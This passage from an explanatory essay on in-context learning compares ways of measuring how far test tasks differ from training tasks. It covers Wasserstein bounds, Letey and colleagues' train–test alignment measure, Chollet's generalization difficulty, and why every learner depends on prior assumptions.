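Their experiments use a different measure, the angle between vectors learned to represent each of seven datasets. GPT-2 detected hateful tweets with 62 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning on one similar dataset and 59 per cent after fine-tuning on one dissimilar dataset. The effect was larger for film reviews, where a bigger GPT-2 model scored 95.7 per cent after training on two similar datasets and 84.7 per cent after two dissimilar ones. These results are evidence that similar training tasks help, but they do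 not test the KL formula.

The Wasserstein distance can rank tasks outside the support. It is the smallest average distance that tasks have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance between two of the functions above is the difference between their slopes, the Wasserstein distance is 3 between slopes of 1 and 2 and slopes of 4 and 5, and it is 39 if the second pair is 40 and 41.

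The bound by Liu and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, uses a version with two levels. It first measures the distance between any two tasks by how far their input–label pairs would have to move, and then measures the distance between distributions over tasks. For a fixed predictor,

```
change in average error ≤ C · W(P, Q)

C = L · ( S + √2 · max(1, S) )
```

S limits how quickly the predictor's answer can change as the prompt changes, and L limits how quickly the error can change as the answer changes. If both are 1, C is about 2.4, so a distance of 0.1 can change the average error by at most 0.24. If S is 100, C is about 241 and the limit rises to 24, which is uninformative if errors only range from 0 to 1. The bound guarantees similar performance when the distributions are close, but it does not imply failure when they are far apart, and Goddard and colleagues' wide-cone networks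 still succeeded in that case.

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, show that a different test distribution can be easier than the training distribution. For a simplified attention layer trained on linear functions, they derive a formula for the error when training and test functions vary in different directions. They also offer a simpler measure of misalignment for intuition, which in each direction divides the variance of the test tasks by the variance of the training tasks, then averages the ratios.

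Suppose the weights of the training functions have a variance of 1.9 in one direction and 0.1 in another. If the test functions have the same variances, the measure is 1. If they vary only in the first direction, with a variance of 2, it is 0.53. If they vary only in the second, with the same variance, it is 10. Both changes move the test distribution away from the training distribution, but only the second makes the tasks less well matched to what the layer learned. In the second case, adding training functions can increase the error. The full measure also predicted errors in standard transformers trained on linear regression, so it is more useful than a bound, but only for a family whose directions are known.

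Nobody can yet compute any of these measures for a model trained on web text, because the text isn't divided into tasks. Even with a list of tasks, researchers would need to know how often each one occurs and have a common scale for how much tasks differ, including tasks as different as translation and sorting reviews. Estimating the distribution by sampling could also require a very large number of tasks. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the error from using T sampled tasks shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/s), where s measures how many independent ways the tasks vary. If s is 20, halving this error takes about a million times as many tasks. They tested their theory only on artificial functions.

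### Generalization difficulty

François Chollet proposed another way of thinking about novelty in 2019. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by building in enough prior knowledge or supplying enough training data. His alternative is to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. He defines generalization difficulty through the lengths of computer programs:

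```
difficulty = (length of the shortest addition that turns the training
              solution into a solution of the test)
             / (length of the shortest solution of the test)
```

The training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. Suppose the shortest program that passes the test is 100 bits long. If adding 10 bits to the training solution is enough to pass the test, the difficulty is 0.1. If it takes 80 bits, the difficulty is 0.8, and the training examples provided little of what the test required.

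For in-context learning, the starting point in the same ratio could be everything the model learned in pretraining. Renaming two classes would then have a very low difficulty, since the only addition needed is which name goes with which class. A rule from an unfamiliar family would usually have a higher difficulty. But no general method can find the shortest program for a task, so researchers can only estimate the ratio, and nobody knows the starting program for a large language model. The definition is more useful for explaining why novelty has degrees than for scoring a test.

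### Why every success depends on prior assumptions

No learner can succeed without favouring some rules over others. Three yes-or-no features give eight possible inputs. If a prompt labels five of them "foo" or "bar", there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label the other three, so eight rules fit the prompt. For each unseen input, four of these rules assign "foo" and four assign "bar". A learner that does better than chance under some of them must do worse under others, and its accuracy on the unseen inputs, averaged over all eight, is always 50 per cent.

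Letey and colleagues conclude that, for in-context learning to work, test tasks cannot be totally unrelated to the training tasks. A model may favour some rules over others because of its architecture as well as its training. If a task counted as "new" only when neither favoured the right rule, no model could reliably learn a new task, and neither could logistic regression or a person.

This argument does not support the view that models only select known tasks. Logistic regression assumes a straight boundary but still has to learn from each new dataset where that boundary lies. Likewise, a transformer can prefer simple or smooth functions in general and still have to learn the correct function from the prompt. The comparisons above can show how specific the model's assumptions are by measuring how far the test tasks can differ from the training tasks before the model does no better than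 applying a familiar rule or copying a label.
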